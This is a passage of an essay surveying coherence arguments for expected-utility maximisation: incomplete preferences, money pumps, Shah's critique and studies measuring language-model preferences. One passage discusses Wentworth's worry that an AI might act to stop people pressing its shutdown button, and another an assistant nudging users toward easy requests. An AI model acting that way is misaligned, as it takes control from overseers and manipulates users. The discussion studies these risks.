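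This pump is weaker than the ones against circular preferences, because the graduate's preferences allow the loss but don't require it. Refusing either swap would have been just as acceptable and prevented the loss. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never settling on an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, a graduate who has given up the better-paid accountancy job for the music job keeps the music job. A graduate who started with the music job could still swap it for ordinary accountancy.

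The policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee both what it will be offered and what it will choose. Suppose the graduate gives up a job in return for a later choice between two others, and the policy rules out one of these because it is worse than the job given up. The graduate would have to act against their preferences only if the remaining job were worse still. But then both jobs would be worse than the original, and a graduate who foresaw this would not have given it up. The same reasoning covers longer series of offers. If the agent cannot foresee its offers or choices and loses something, Thornley blames its ignorance rather than the gaps in its preferences.

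Like resolute choice, the policy conflicts with Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability because it makes the agent's choices depend on options it can no longer reach. But it is much less demanding. The resolute agent in the Allais example has to leave the switch alone when it would prefer to move it. The graduate who keeps the music job doesn't prefer ordinary accountancy to it, so the earlier choice only settles which job to take where the graduate's preferences don't.

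### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he could supply the missing argument. He said that an agent with circular preferences loses pennies. If an agent had no ranking of two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and he did not expect the agent to object, since it had no preference either way. Once completeness and transitivity were established, the complete class theorem would supply the rest of the argument.

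Thornley answered that an agent with no preference between two options can still refuse to swap them, and that his policy specifies when it should. He also pointed out that the argument about losing pennies by trading in a circle counts only against circular preferences, which is weaker than showing that preferences must be transitive. For example, an agent might prefer onion pizza to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, but not rank onion against mushroom. Its preferences would be neither transitive nor circular.

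Another commenter tried to construct a money pump against this agent. The agent first chooses between onion and mushroom, and sometimes takes mushroom. It then pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple and another to swap pineapple for onion, so it has spent two pennies on a slice it could have had for free at the start. But if the agent knows about the later offers, it realises that taking mushroom would leave it with onion and two fewer pennies, so it takes onion immediately.

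The commenter then pointed out that the agent would pay a penny to take onion immediately, because losing one penny is better than losing two. But if there were no later offers, it would sometimes take mushroom even when onion was free. So the agent is paying to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, though it is not a dominated strategy. He also said he had become less sure that we should assume advanced agents know their offers in advance. Without that assumption, the two-penny pump works.

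Yudkowsky also questioned what such examples prove. A rock has no preferences, so it never follows a dominated strategy either. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future and avoids dominated strategies without being a maximiser. Thornley replied that a rock is a poor comparison, since we can describe it as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. His own example was an agent that can be as powerful as one likes but has a gap in its preferences like the graduate's. When a commenter objected that an agent with one gap hardly differs from a maximiser, Thornley agreed, but said that agents can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies.

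This is enough to refute premise 1 as stated, but Yudkowsky's challenge has some force. A strategy is dominated only if the agent prefers what another strategy would get it, so the more pairs an agent leaves unranked, the fewer of its strategies can be dominated. An agent with no preferences at all could do anything without choosing a dominated strategy. Avoiding dominated strategies is therefore weaker evidence that an agent is good at getting what it wants when the agent leaves more pairs unranked.

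### A precise version of the claim

*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a post responding to this debate, tries to turn premise 1 into a statement that one could prove or refute. It describes a game in which a single player makes a series of moves. A hidden state contains everything the player does not know, including the results of all future dice rolls. The player receives some information on each turn, and the outcome depends on the hidden state and the moves. The player may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. We compare two strategies' outcomes in each hidden state to decide whether one dominates the other.

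The conjecture is that every undominated strategy maximises expected utility, for some probabilities over the hidden states and some utility function that respects the player's ranking of outcomes. The post then gives a counterexample, a game in which the hidden state is a whole number. The player can refuse to play, in which case nothing happens, or name a number by pressing a button that many times. The player loses if the number matches the hidden one and wins otherwise.

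Refusing to play is not dominated, because every number the player could name loses in one hidden state. But no maximiser would refuse. If losing is 999,999 times as bad as winning is good, naming a number is worthwhile when its chance of matching is below one in a million. The chances of all the numbers add up to one, so at most a million numbers can have a chance of one in a million or more, which leaves infinitely many worth naming. The same argument works however bad losing is.

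This player has no gaps in its preferences, since it prefers winning to getting nothing and getting nothing to losing. The conjecture fails here because there are infinitely many hidden states, so the example does little to support Thornley's case about completeness. According to the post, the conjecture holds when only the first move matters, by the complete class theorem. This result must assume a limited number of possible moves, since a player who could name any number in one move would face the same problem. The post leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum length.

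One commenter objected that someone who refuses every bet just because they could lose is passing up free money, so the definition of a dominated strategy must be too strict. The post's author replied that the theorem was supposed to give the player a reason to think in terms of odds, so it can't assume that the odds are good. The commenter's intuition is hard to resist in this game, but it relies on the kind of reasoning the argument is meant to justify.

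Another commenter gave an example against Thornley's policy. Someone turns down a first suitor, and each later one seems worse than the first. Following the policy, they refuse them all and end up alone. If they do not rank being alone against marrying any of the suitors, they have not followed a dominated strategy. Most people would still say that something went wrong. A planner who did not know which suitors would come might have done better with a less rigid rule.

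### Planning with gaps

Thornley's policy works when the agent knows which trades it will be offered. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a more general rule and proves that it also works under uncertainty. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. An opportunistic agent also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely allow it to. The graduate who might accept both swaps is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

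Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent starts each choice by setting aside any available plan that is unacceptable by its own ranking. It then picks any remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. This second step only selects among acceptable plans, so the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences.

He assumes only that preferences never form a circle of "at least as good as" comparisons in which at least one step is a strict preference, so they need not be transitive. Under this assumption, if there is no uncertainty, even an agent that cannot look ahead is safe from pumps that force a loss. An agent that looks ahead and follows the full rule is also opportunistic.

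Under uncertainty, Petersen proves the same result for an agent that picks its favourite available plan at each choice, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The result holds without this condition for agents that reason backwards from their later choices. The second part of the rule matters for these agents, because Petersen also shows that they can miss sure gains if they use only the first part.

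These theorems assume that the agent has definite probabilities, stable preferences and finitely many plans. They show that gaps alone do not lead an agent into dominated strategies, whereas premise 1 requires that they do. They don't show that an agent with gaps will follow such a rule, or that it would keep its gaps if it could remove them.

### Filling the gaps by contract

John Wentworth once held a view close to Thornley's. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he imagined an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom, and saw nothing wrong with this. Nate Soares changed Wentworth's mind in conversations about financial markets, which Soares retells in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth and Lorell then argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better to commit in advance to trades that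 fill them.

Their example has two people, David and John, who share a pizza and have these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The pair swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they don't rank anchovy against either. Their preferences follow the same pattern as the graduate's, with mushroom as the original option and pepperoni as the slightly improved version.

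Suppose they start with cheese and get two offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni. They accept the first offer whatever it is. If they then have mushroom and the second offer is pepperoni, they swap again. At least one of them refuses any other swap. They end up with mushroom with probability 2/9, anchovy with probability 3/9 and pepperoni with probability 4/9.

John and David could sign a contract before the offers arrive. John agrees to swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The probabilities become 1/9 for mushroom, 3/9 for anchovy and 5/9 for pepperoni. Anchovy is as likely as before, but a probability of 1/9 has moved from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. Each person's expected utility rises from 19/9 to 20/9. The pair now have a complete ranking of the three toppings, with pepperoni first and mushroom last.

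The contract may need adjusting if, for example, the second offer is pepperoni two thirds of the time, and mushroom and anchovy one sixth of the time each. David would then give up a lot of anchovy and get little in return. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery at signing, in which John gives up his veto for certain but David gives up his only with probability 1/4.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
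|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2/18 | 6/18 | 10/18 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 1/18 | 3/18 | 14/18 | 2.11 | 2.61 |
| David's veto depends on the lottery | 1/18 | 6/18 | 11/18 | 2.28 | 2.28 |

If David keeps his veto in the lottery, the pair still have no ranking of anchovy and pepperoni, but both are now better than mushroom, so a utility function can treat the two toppings as tied. Wentworth and Lorell argue more generally that whenever an agent prefers one option to another and does not rank a third against either, some lottery over ways of filling the gaps will shift probability from a worse option to a better one. If there are no such triples, a utility function represents the preferences. They conclude that preferences with gaps are unstable because an agent gains by filling the gaps.

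They present this as a sketch rather than a full proof, and point out several weaknesses. David and John look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This would make sense if a far-sighted designer, or a process like evolution, had shaped the preferences of a short-sighted agent. The argument also assumes that the two agree on how likely each offer is. If they disagree, there may be no lottery that both would accept, though they might make up for this by betting with each other. Bargaining could also break down. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation cannot always complete trades that would benefit both. This matters more for two people than for a single agent with gaps in its preferences, because a single agent has no information to hide from itself.

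### Replies to the contract argument

Thornley replied that the veto rule, not the gaps, causes the loss in the pizza example. Suppose the graduate has the ordinary accountancy job and can swap it for music, and then swap music for better-paid accountancy. Someone who swaps only for something they prefer will never make the first swap, and so will miss the better-paid job. Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, applies to whole sequences of trades. The agent avoids any sequence if another is at least as good by every one of its utility functions and better by at least one. It then picks freely among the rest. Under this rule, the graduate would make the first swap and could then either keep music or take better-paid accountancy.

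Wentworth answered that agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley responded by treating an uncertain sequence of trades as a gamble. Suppose a graduate who swaps accountancy for music has an even chance of then being offered the better-paid accountancy job, and would take it. The swap is then a gamble with an even chance of music or better-paid accountancy. If love has a weight of 0.4, the gamble is worth 5.3 and accountancy is worth 6. If love has a weight of 0.6, the gamble is worth 5.2 and accountancy is worth 4. Accountancy is better under the first weight and worse under the second, so the graduate has no preference and can reasonably stay in accountancy.

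A commenter objected that the graduate should make the swap, because half the time it leads to something better than accountancy and the other half to something the graduate can't rank against it. Thornley replied that this principle leads to circular preferences. Music would be better than a coin toss between slightly worse music and better-paid accountancy, and that toss would be better than accountancy. But accountancy would be better than a toss between slightly worse accountancy and slightly better music, and that second toss would be better than music.

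This defence does not justify the vetoes in the pizza example. David and John do not know their offers either, but both expect to do better under the contract. An agent that compared whole strategies at the start would therefore reject the vetoes without needing a contract. But it would also look like a maximiser. If it can randomise, every undominated strategy maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities, for the same reason that a ruler fits against the edge of Robert's possible budgets. With equal weights, for example, mushroom totals 3, anchovy 4 and pepperoni 5, which gives the ranking in the first contract.

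An agent that cannot rank every pair of options can use different weights in different games, so a single utility function may not fit all its choices. The dispute is then about what counts as one game. If the agent makes a single plan for its whole future, it may behave like a utility maximiser from then on.

Petersen calls this worry trammelling. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could acceptably have gone the other way, and might do so if it faced the same choice again. In his view, the mule's preferences are therefore still incomplete.

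In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that this merely moves all the trammelling to the first moment. After that, he argued, the agent acts as if its preferences were complete, and its actions are what matter in practice. The dispute matters for whether an AI will let people shut it down. Thornley hopes to build AI systems with preference gaps between earlier and later shutdown, so that they would not spend resources to affect the timing. Wentworth worries that such a system might pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then act to prevent anyone from pressing it.

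Petersen replied that an agent that finds both outcomes acceptable has no reason to give anything up to change their probabilities, and that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions on how the agent chooses. This makes the plan Wentworth fears less likely, but the reply relies on those extra conditions as well as on the gaps in the agent's preferences.

Petersen also considers agents that discover options they had never thought of. He proves that if a decision continues further than the agent expected but contains no new outcomes, none of the agent's gaps fill. New outcomes may fill some gaps. But suppose the options fall into separate classes, such as accountancy jobs and music jobs, and the agent ranks every pair within a class and no pair across classes. Its choice among the best options of the different classes then always remains open. This assumption is quite demanding because it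 excludes any option that is worse than everything else, like the cheese pizza. The agent would rank cheese against anchovy and mushroom, but not those two against each other.

Thornley also argued that a far-sighted designer would not always want to fill a short-sighted agent's gaps. In his example, an agent chooses between accountancy and music. Half the time, choosing music would later allow it to swap to better-paid accountancy. The other half, choosing accountancy would later allow it to swap to better-paid music. If the agent chooses accountancy with probability p, it misses a better version of the job it chose with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is always one half, so the designer can't improve on this by making the agent always choose the same job. If the first case instead has a probability of 60 per cent, always choosing music lowers the chance of a miss to 40 per cent, but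 the designer would have to give the agent foresight to lower it further.

He conceded that even if nothing pushes an agent to fill the gaps in its preferences, it may have no reason to stop someone else from filling them, or to keep them when it redesigns itself. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because an agent whose preferences changed would later choose things it now considers worse. But filling a gap may only lead the agent to choose something it already found acceptable.

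### Several utility functions that must agree

David and John's shared preferences come from two utility functions, and so do the graduate's. In *Expected Utility Theory Without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a set of utility functions can represent any agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity. The agent considers one gamble at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. If two functions in the set rank the gambles in opposite orders, the agent does not rank them. If the preferences are complete, a single function is enough, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

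In the graduate's case, two utility functions, one for each end of the range, are enough to represent every weight between 0.4 and 0.6. A career's value changes linearly with the weight, so if one career is better at both ends, it is also better at every weight in between. The same is true of gambles. An even chance of music or better-paid accountancy had a definite expected utility at each weight, and the graduate's lack of a ranking followed from comparing those utilities with the utilities of accountancy.

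The result is more complicated when the agent also has to supply its own probabilities. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) removed completeness from a standard set of axioms for such cases. The remaining axioms yield a set of expected-utility functions in which the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world where it occurs. Nau had to strengthen another axiom to get a set of ordinary pairs, each with one probability function and one utility function.

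A commenter on Thornley's post suggested picturing an agent with gaps in its preferences as rolling a die before each game to decide which of its utility functions to maximise. This picture fits many choices but not all. Robert, the hospital administrator, could reasonably save four children and four older patients rather than ten of either group. An agent that rolled a die would never choose this budget, because no exchange rate between children and older patients makes it the best one.

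The set of functions determines which options the agent ranks, but not what the agent does when the functions disagree. The agent might keep what it has, pick at random, or follow a plan it made earlier. These rules led to different results for David and John even though their utilities stayed the same.

An agent can also judge its options by more than one number and still rank every pair. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) describes agents that first compare how seriously each act is expected to violate their duties, rounded so that tiny risks count as zero, and use expected value only to break ties. These agents violate a condition equivalent to independence, so they do not maximise the expectation of any single quantity.

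Incomplete preferences can still be represented with numbers. Suppose a laboratory director can't say how much risk to the laboratory's survival a cure would be worth. The director then has no single number to maximise, but if the other axioms hold, a set of utility functions still accounts for every preference the director does have, including preferences between risky research programmes. Each function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so the set still depends on a fixed outcome space, just as a single utility function does.

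## From choices that fit a utility function to having a goal

If the dominated-strategy argument succeeds, a capable agent's choices fit some utility function, so the agent acts as if it were maximising that function. People who worry about advanced AI usually want the stronger conclusion that the agent has a goal it will pursue across many situations, perhaps gathering resources and resisting interference along the way. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argued that this stronger conclusion does not follow, because any behaviour fits some utility function.

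### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah starts from an agent's policy, a rule that gives its action after every possible history of the world. He then defines a utility function that rewards the agent for doing exactly what it does anyway:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Each second, a robot can twitch, roll forward or stay still, and it always twitches. If a utility function gives one point for each twitch, the robot scores 3 over three seconds. Any other behaviour would score less, so the robot maximises this function. It also maximises a simpler function that gives 1 to the complete history the robot produces and 0 to every other history.

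The same trick works for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and for one that follows a long table of random actions. None of these agents seems to want anything. Nobody can money-pump the robot, because it would not pay for any trade.

Shah argues that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content, because most of its axioms concern gambles. If we only watch an agent choose one history over another in a world without chance, only transitivity matters, and we can satisfy it by ranking the history the agent chose above the ones it passed up. In his view, the theorem is useful to someone who already has beliefs and a ranking of outcomes and wants to know how to act on them.

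Bales shows that even the choices of an agent that pays to trade in a circle fit a utility function if we count the same item at different times as different outcomes. Gustafsson's restriction on such redescriptions may rule this out, but that restriction isn't one of the four axioms.

Richard Ngo made a related objection in a 2019 post, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites him, along with Shah and Bales, for the point that many kinds of behaviour trivially count as maximising utility, even that of an "agent" that does nothing. Real-world behaviour is easy to describe this way because no situation ever recurs exactly, so an agent that seems to reverse an earlier choice is always choosing in a slightly different situation.

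One could object that the twitching robot isn't intelligent, but Shah answers that it could contain an accurate model of the world that never affects what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but points out that this is a fact about what people build, not about what intelligence implies. He also expects an agent that explicitly computes with a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that fits inside the agent must be fairly simple. So his objection is mainly to inferring a goal from choices that merely fit a utility function.

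The distinction matters for the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, except that it mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. That function is slightly wrong, but the worst the error can lead to is a stubbed toe. The warning makes sense for functions built around a broad goal that is slightly wrong, but the coherence arguments don't show that an agent has such a goal.

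### Pressure from inside the agent

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that a twitching agent could logically be maximising a utility function, but thinks coherence could still make goal-directed behaviour more likely without ruling anything else out. She also argues that finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour does not show that the agent is coherent, because the behaviour may frustrate the agent's own preferences.

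She compares two couples, each sitting in a parked car. The first is happy to stay there, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once that couple settles its argument.

Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for worse access than the $5 membership gave, and can't attend the morning classes. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change. Its makers have a reason to change it too, and competitors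 that waste less may replace it.

Grace expects such changes to tidy up an agent's existing preferences instead of replacing them with strange ones. An agent that is sometimes willing to trade fifteen blue balls for a red one, and sometimes only ten, will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting one particular sequence of trades for its own sake. With a consistent rate, it would waste less and so be more effective at getting whatever it already wanted.

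This is a good answer to anyone who takes Shah's construction to show that coherence has no effect on behaviour. However, it assumes that the agent starts with something like preferences. Grace says the arguments don't obviously apply to a creature that only tends to behave in certain ways. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure comes from conflict between preferences, so it may have little effect on an agent that merely leaves some pairs of options unranked.

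### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *a simple toy coherence theorem*, respond to Shah's construction differently, by limiting what the utility function can depend on. Their agent moves through a series of states, one per time step. It always sees the whole current state, and each action leads to a definite next state. Utility depends only on the state at a final time T, not on earlier states or the actions taken along the way.

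Trivially, every policy is optimal if every final state has the same value. The theorem shows that some policies are not optimal for any other assignment of values, and identifies which ones.

Suppose that in this setting the twitching robot stands on one square of a floor and could roll to any other square in a single step, but always twitches on the spot. The state is the square it occupies. When it starts on square 1, it stays there although it could have reached square 2, so if the policy is optimal, square 1 must be at least as good as square 2. The same reasoning applies when it starts on square 2, so the two squares must have equal value, as must every other pair. Shah's trick no longer works, because the utility function depends only on the square and can't reward the twitching itself.

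The general proof involves finding what Wentworth and Lorell call inconsistent revealed preferences. Suppose a robot can reach either of two prize rooms, A and B, from both the front door and the side door of a building. It goes to A when it enters by the front door and to B when it enters by the side door. If either room were worth more than the other, one of these choices would be a mistake, so the policy can be optimal only if the rooms have the same value.

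For choices made earlier, one works backwards from the end. The value of a state S at time t is the value of the best state reachable from it at the next step:

V[S, t] = max V[S′, t+1], over the states S′ reachable from S.

Suppose A and B are two states at some earlier time, and the policy chooses inconsistently between them. They must then have equal value at that time. An optimal policy always reaches the best final state it can, so the final state it reaches from A must have the same value as the one it reaches from B. These equalities chain together, so if X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, all three are equal. If the chain includes every final state, only the trivial values are left, with every final state valued the same. Otherwise, the final states fall into two or more groups, and we can rank the groups by which ones the policy chooses over others and number them in that order.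 The rankings can't form a cycle, because a cycle would have been another inconsistency and would have merged the groups.

The proof doesn't involve trades or anyone trying to exploit the agent, which Wentworth and Lorell consider an advantage. It also extends to policies that are only close to optimal. But the theorem yields values and no probabilities, because it leaves out uncertainty about the current state. Wentworth and Lorell say that adding this uncertainty would destroy the proof.

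Requiring the utility function to be non-trivial also sets a low bar, because a robot can meet it without having much of a goal. Suppose the robot on the floor still twitches on the spot, except that it always rolls off one particular square if it starts there. Its behavior is now optimal for a utility function that assigns 0 to that square and 1 to all the others.

The result depends mostly on the rule that only the final state counts, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. If one can freely choose rewards for the earlier steps, any policy is optimal again. The rule's effect also depends on what a state includes. Suppose the state includes a counter that records the robot's twitches. Twitching all the time is then the best way to reach a high final reading. A commenter on the theorem makes the same point with the prize rooms. If the final states are "room A by the front door" and "room B by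 the side door", the robot never faces the same choice twice, so its choices can't be inconsistent.

Another commenter dismisses this as a technicality. Everything that happens leaves some physical trace, so in principle a wish never to use one's little finger could be restated as a wish about the exact speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. But the commenter argues that no agent can measure such traces and that, as far as anyone can tell, different actions can lead to the same outcome. Wentworth adds that the theorem assumes an agent that observes the entire state, which no real agent does in that much detail.

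The theorem therefore assumes that an agent cares only about the state of the world at some later time, not how it came about. Wanting a cure to exist in 2050 fits this assumption, but wanting to find one without deceiving any patients doesn't, unless the world in 2050 still contains a record of any deception. Shah had already noted that a utility function over snapshots of the world can't capture everything we are interested in, and that nothing forces an AI system to have one.

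Wentworth argues in defence that the alternatives are mostly short-sighted. If an agent's behaviour fits only utility functions about its immediate surroundings, the agent is not putting much pressure on the rest of the world. An agent that makes and carries out long-term plans must come close to maximising something far away. A commenter replied that the theorem begs the question by starting with values over outcomes, when coherence theorems are supposed to derive such values from preferences. The commenter also saw a large gap between having preferences about some resource and maximising it relentlessly. Both criticisms seem fair, but the theorem does answer the charge that maximising utility is always an empty description, because some behaviour fails to fit once we fix what the utility function is about.

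### Would capable agents avoid exploitation?

All of this assumes that capable agents will avoid dominated strategies. The usual reason is that developers, market competition and AI systems themselves will push strongly towards making AI competent, and wasting resources is incompetent. Bales accepts that this pressure will probably make AI systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be, but doubts that it will make them fully immune to exploitation.

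Bales first points to company boards, which operate under fierce competition and often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The majority's preferences are then circular, even though each member's can be consistent. Companies keep voting this way, so presumably the circular preferences do them little harm or the voting has other advantages. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because an agent with a more detailed picture of the world has more preferences to keep consistent. He describes these arguments as handwavy, but the board example is at least good evidence that an organisation can be both successful and exploitable.

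Bales's main argument weighs the benefits of being immune to money pumps against the drawbacks. An agent gains nothing from immunity to money pumps that nobody will run. An adversary running one has to know about the agent's inconsistent preferences and control the goods involved. An adversary who can do that may find it easier to lie, make threats or trade on better information, and an agent that satisfies every axiom is still vulnerable to all of these. Bales allows that ordinary events could lead an agent through a losing series of choices without an adversary, but he thinks this justifies protection only against losses that are likely to occur.

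Effort spent on consistency could have gone into something else, such as understanding the stock market better. Maximising expected utility over a detailed set of possibilities also takes more computation than any agent could do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara, who showed that agents can compute choices that satisfy the axioms in a reasonable time for some simple classes of utility functions, but not for a large class of others. An agent with one of those other functions can either settle for approximately maximising it, or satisfy the axioms and give up on doing even approximately well by its original function.

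The last drawback Bales describes applies to an agent that redesigns itself or trains a successor. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor has to lack one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C. That successor would pay to swap C for A, even though the original agent prefers C. This challenges Grace, who expected incoherent agents to want to reform. Although an agent with circular preferences has a reason to stop losing pennies, it also has a reason to object to each way of doing so.

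He concludes that AI systems will probably move towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they often meet or in which someone might exploit them. This is close to Grace's position and much weaker than premise 2. He argues that even then, we could predict little about such a system's behaviour without knowing more about its utility function. We might learn more by studying how developers train current systems, or from an argument that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. But then knowing about the system's goals might be more informative than knowing that it maximises utility.

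Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers need not aim for agents that are consistent across every situation. We generally want a tool to do its job in one context and have no preferences about others. Giving an assistant a separate reward for each kind of task would not achieve this. If it adds up its rewards, and easy requests earn 10 points while hard ones earn 2, it has an incentive to persuade its user to make easy requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the assistant should rank outcomes only against others under the same schedule of contexts, though they say it remains unclear how to build this at scale.

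### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers have also begun to check how well the choices of existing AI systems fit a utility function. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property." They gave 23 language models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, because models' answers can depend on the order.

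They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are one half, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Among the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a circle, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce circles in 25 per cent of cases. Larger models also valued a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at closer to the average value of its prizes than smaller models did.

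These results are evidence for the first reading of "a maximised quantity", on which the agent's choices merely fit some utility function. They also avoid Shah's objection, because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance and tested the utilities against the choices, so a model could have failed. But the results don't show that the preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues took the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign of completeness, but a model allowed to answer only "A" or "B" has to choose even if it has no ranking of the two. Revealing a preferential gap would take something like Thornley's small-improvement test.

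Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a single ranking is enough to predict a model's preferences. They gave seven open-weight models every possible pair from four sets of 50 items. For two sets, the models made value judgements about which joke is funnier and whom a runaway car should hit. For the other two, they judged which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. If the answers came from a single ranking with the same kind of random noise on every item, a model that chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Nearly all the models failed this test on nearly all the sets. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than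 an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

They found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the answers better. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. They think the inconsistencies come from averaging over several coherent points of view, much as a board can make inconsistent decisions even when each member votes consistently.

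The factual questions make this interpretation less convincing. OLMo 3 7B also needed almost five rankings for the populations of cities, which have a correct order that doesn't depend on values. Patchy knowledge seems a likelier explanation for that result, and something similar could explain the dilemmas. The test also assumes a stricter model than the one Mazeika and colleagues used, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. If A is very noisy, it can beat B 52 per cent of the time and C 54 per cent of the time even though B beats C almost always. A true circle, like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman, is inconsistent with both models. The seven language models tested were also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency improves with size.

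On the second reading, the agent computes with a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues looked for this inside the models by training linear predictors on the models' internal activity. In larger models, the utilities recovered this way predicted choices almost as accurately as the fitted utilities did. So the models contain information about which outcomes they would choose, but this doesn't show that they use it to choose. Testing that would require changing the internal activity and seeing whether the choices change to match.

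They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This suggests the rankings carry over to other kinds of question, although naming a favourite painting is still close to stating a preference.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the rankings affect how well a model works. They first repeated the preference measurements on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models compared the entries without knowing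 which outcome was at stake.

| What changed in the instructions | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked rather than low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well rather than not | 76.8% |
| "World-class" rather than "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome rather than no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The other rows show that the models could have written better or worse, and that the judges would have noticed. Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor. They did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they didn't completely ignore the prize, but training to avoid harmful requests could explain this even if they didn't believe in the sponsor. The experiment counts against the idea that the models'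 utilities work as general goals, though the models may still compute utilities when they compare two outcomes.

Measurements closer to action may be more informative. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain results, and finds that these estimates describe later actions much better than the models' stated preferences do.

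The third reading, on which the agent wants more of some countable thing, has the least support. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about quantities, such as numbers of lives saved in different countries, and found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the utilities followed a logarithmic curve, so going from 10 lives to 20 added as much as going from 100 to 200. The questions also offered only quantities, so a preference for larger numbers isn't evidence that the model is trying to increase a count in the world. Zhou and Ackerman used a number of lives saved as the prize in three of their four groups of outcomes, and the models did not write any better for the prizes they ranked higher.

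## The objection that a goal to create something new must be abstract

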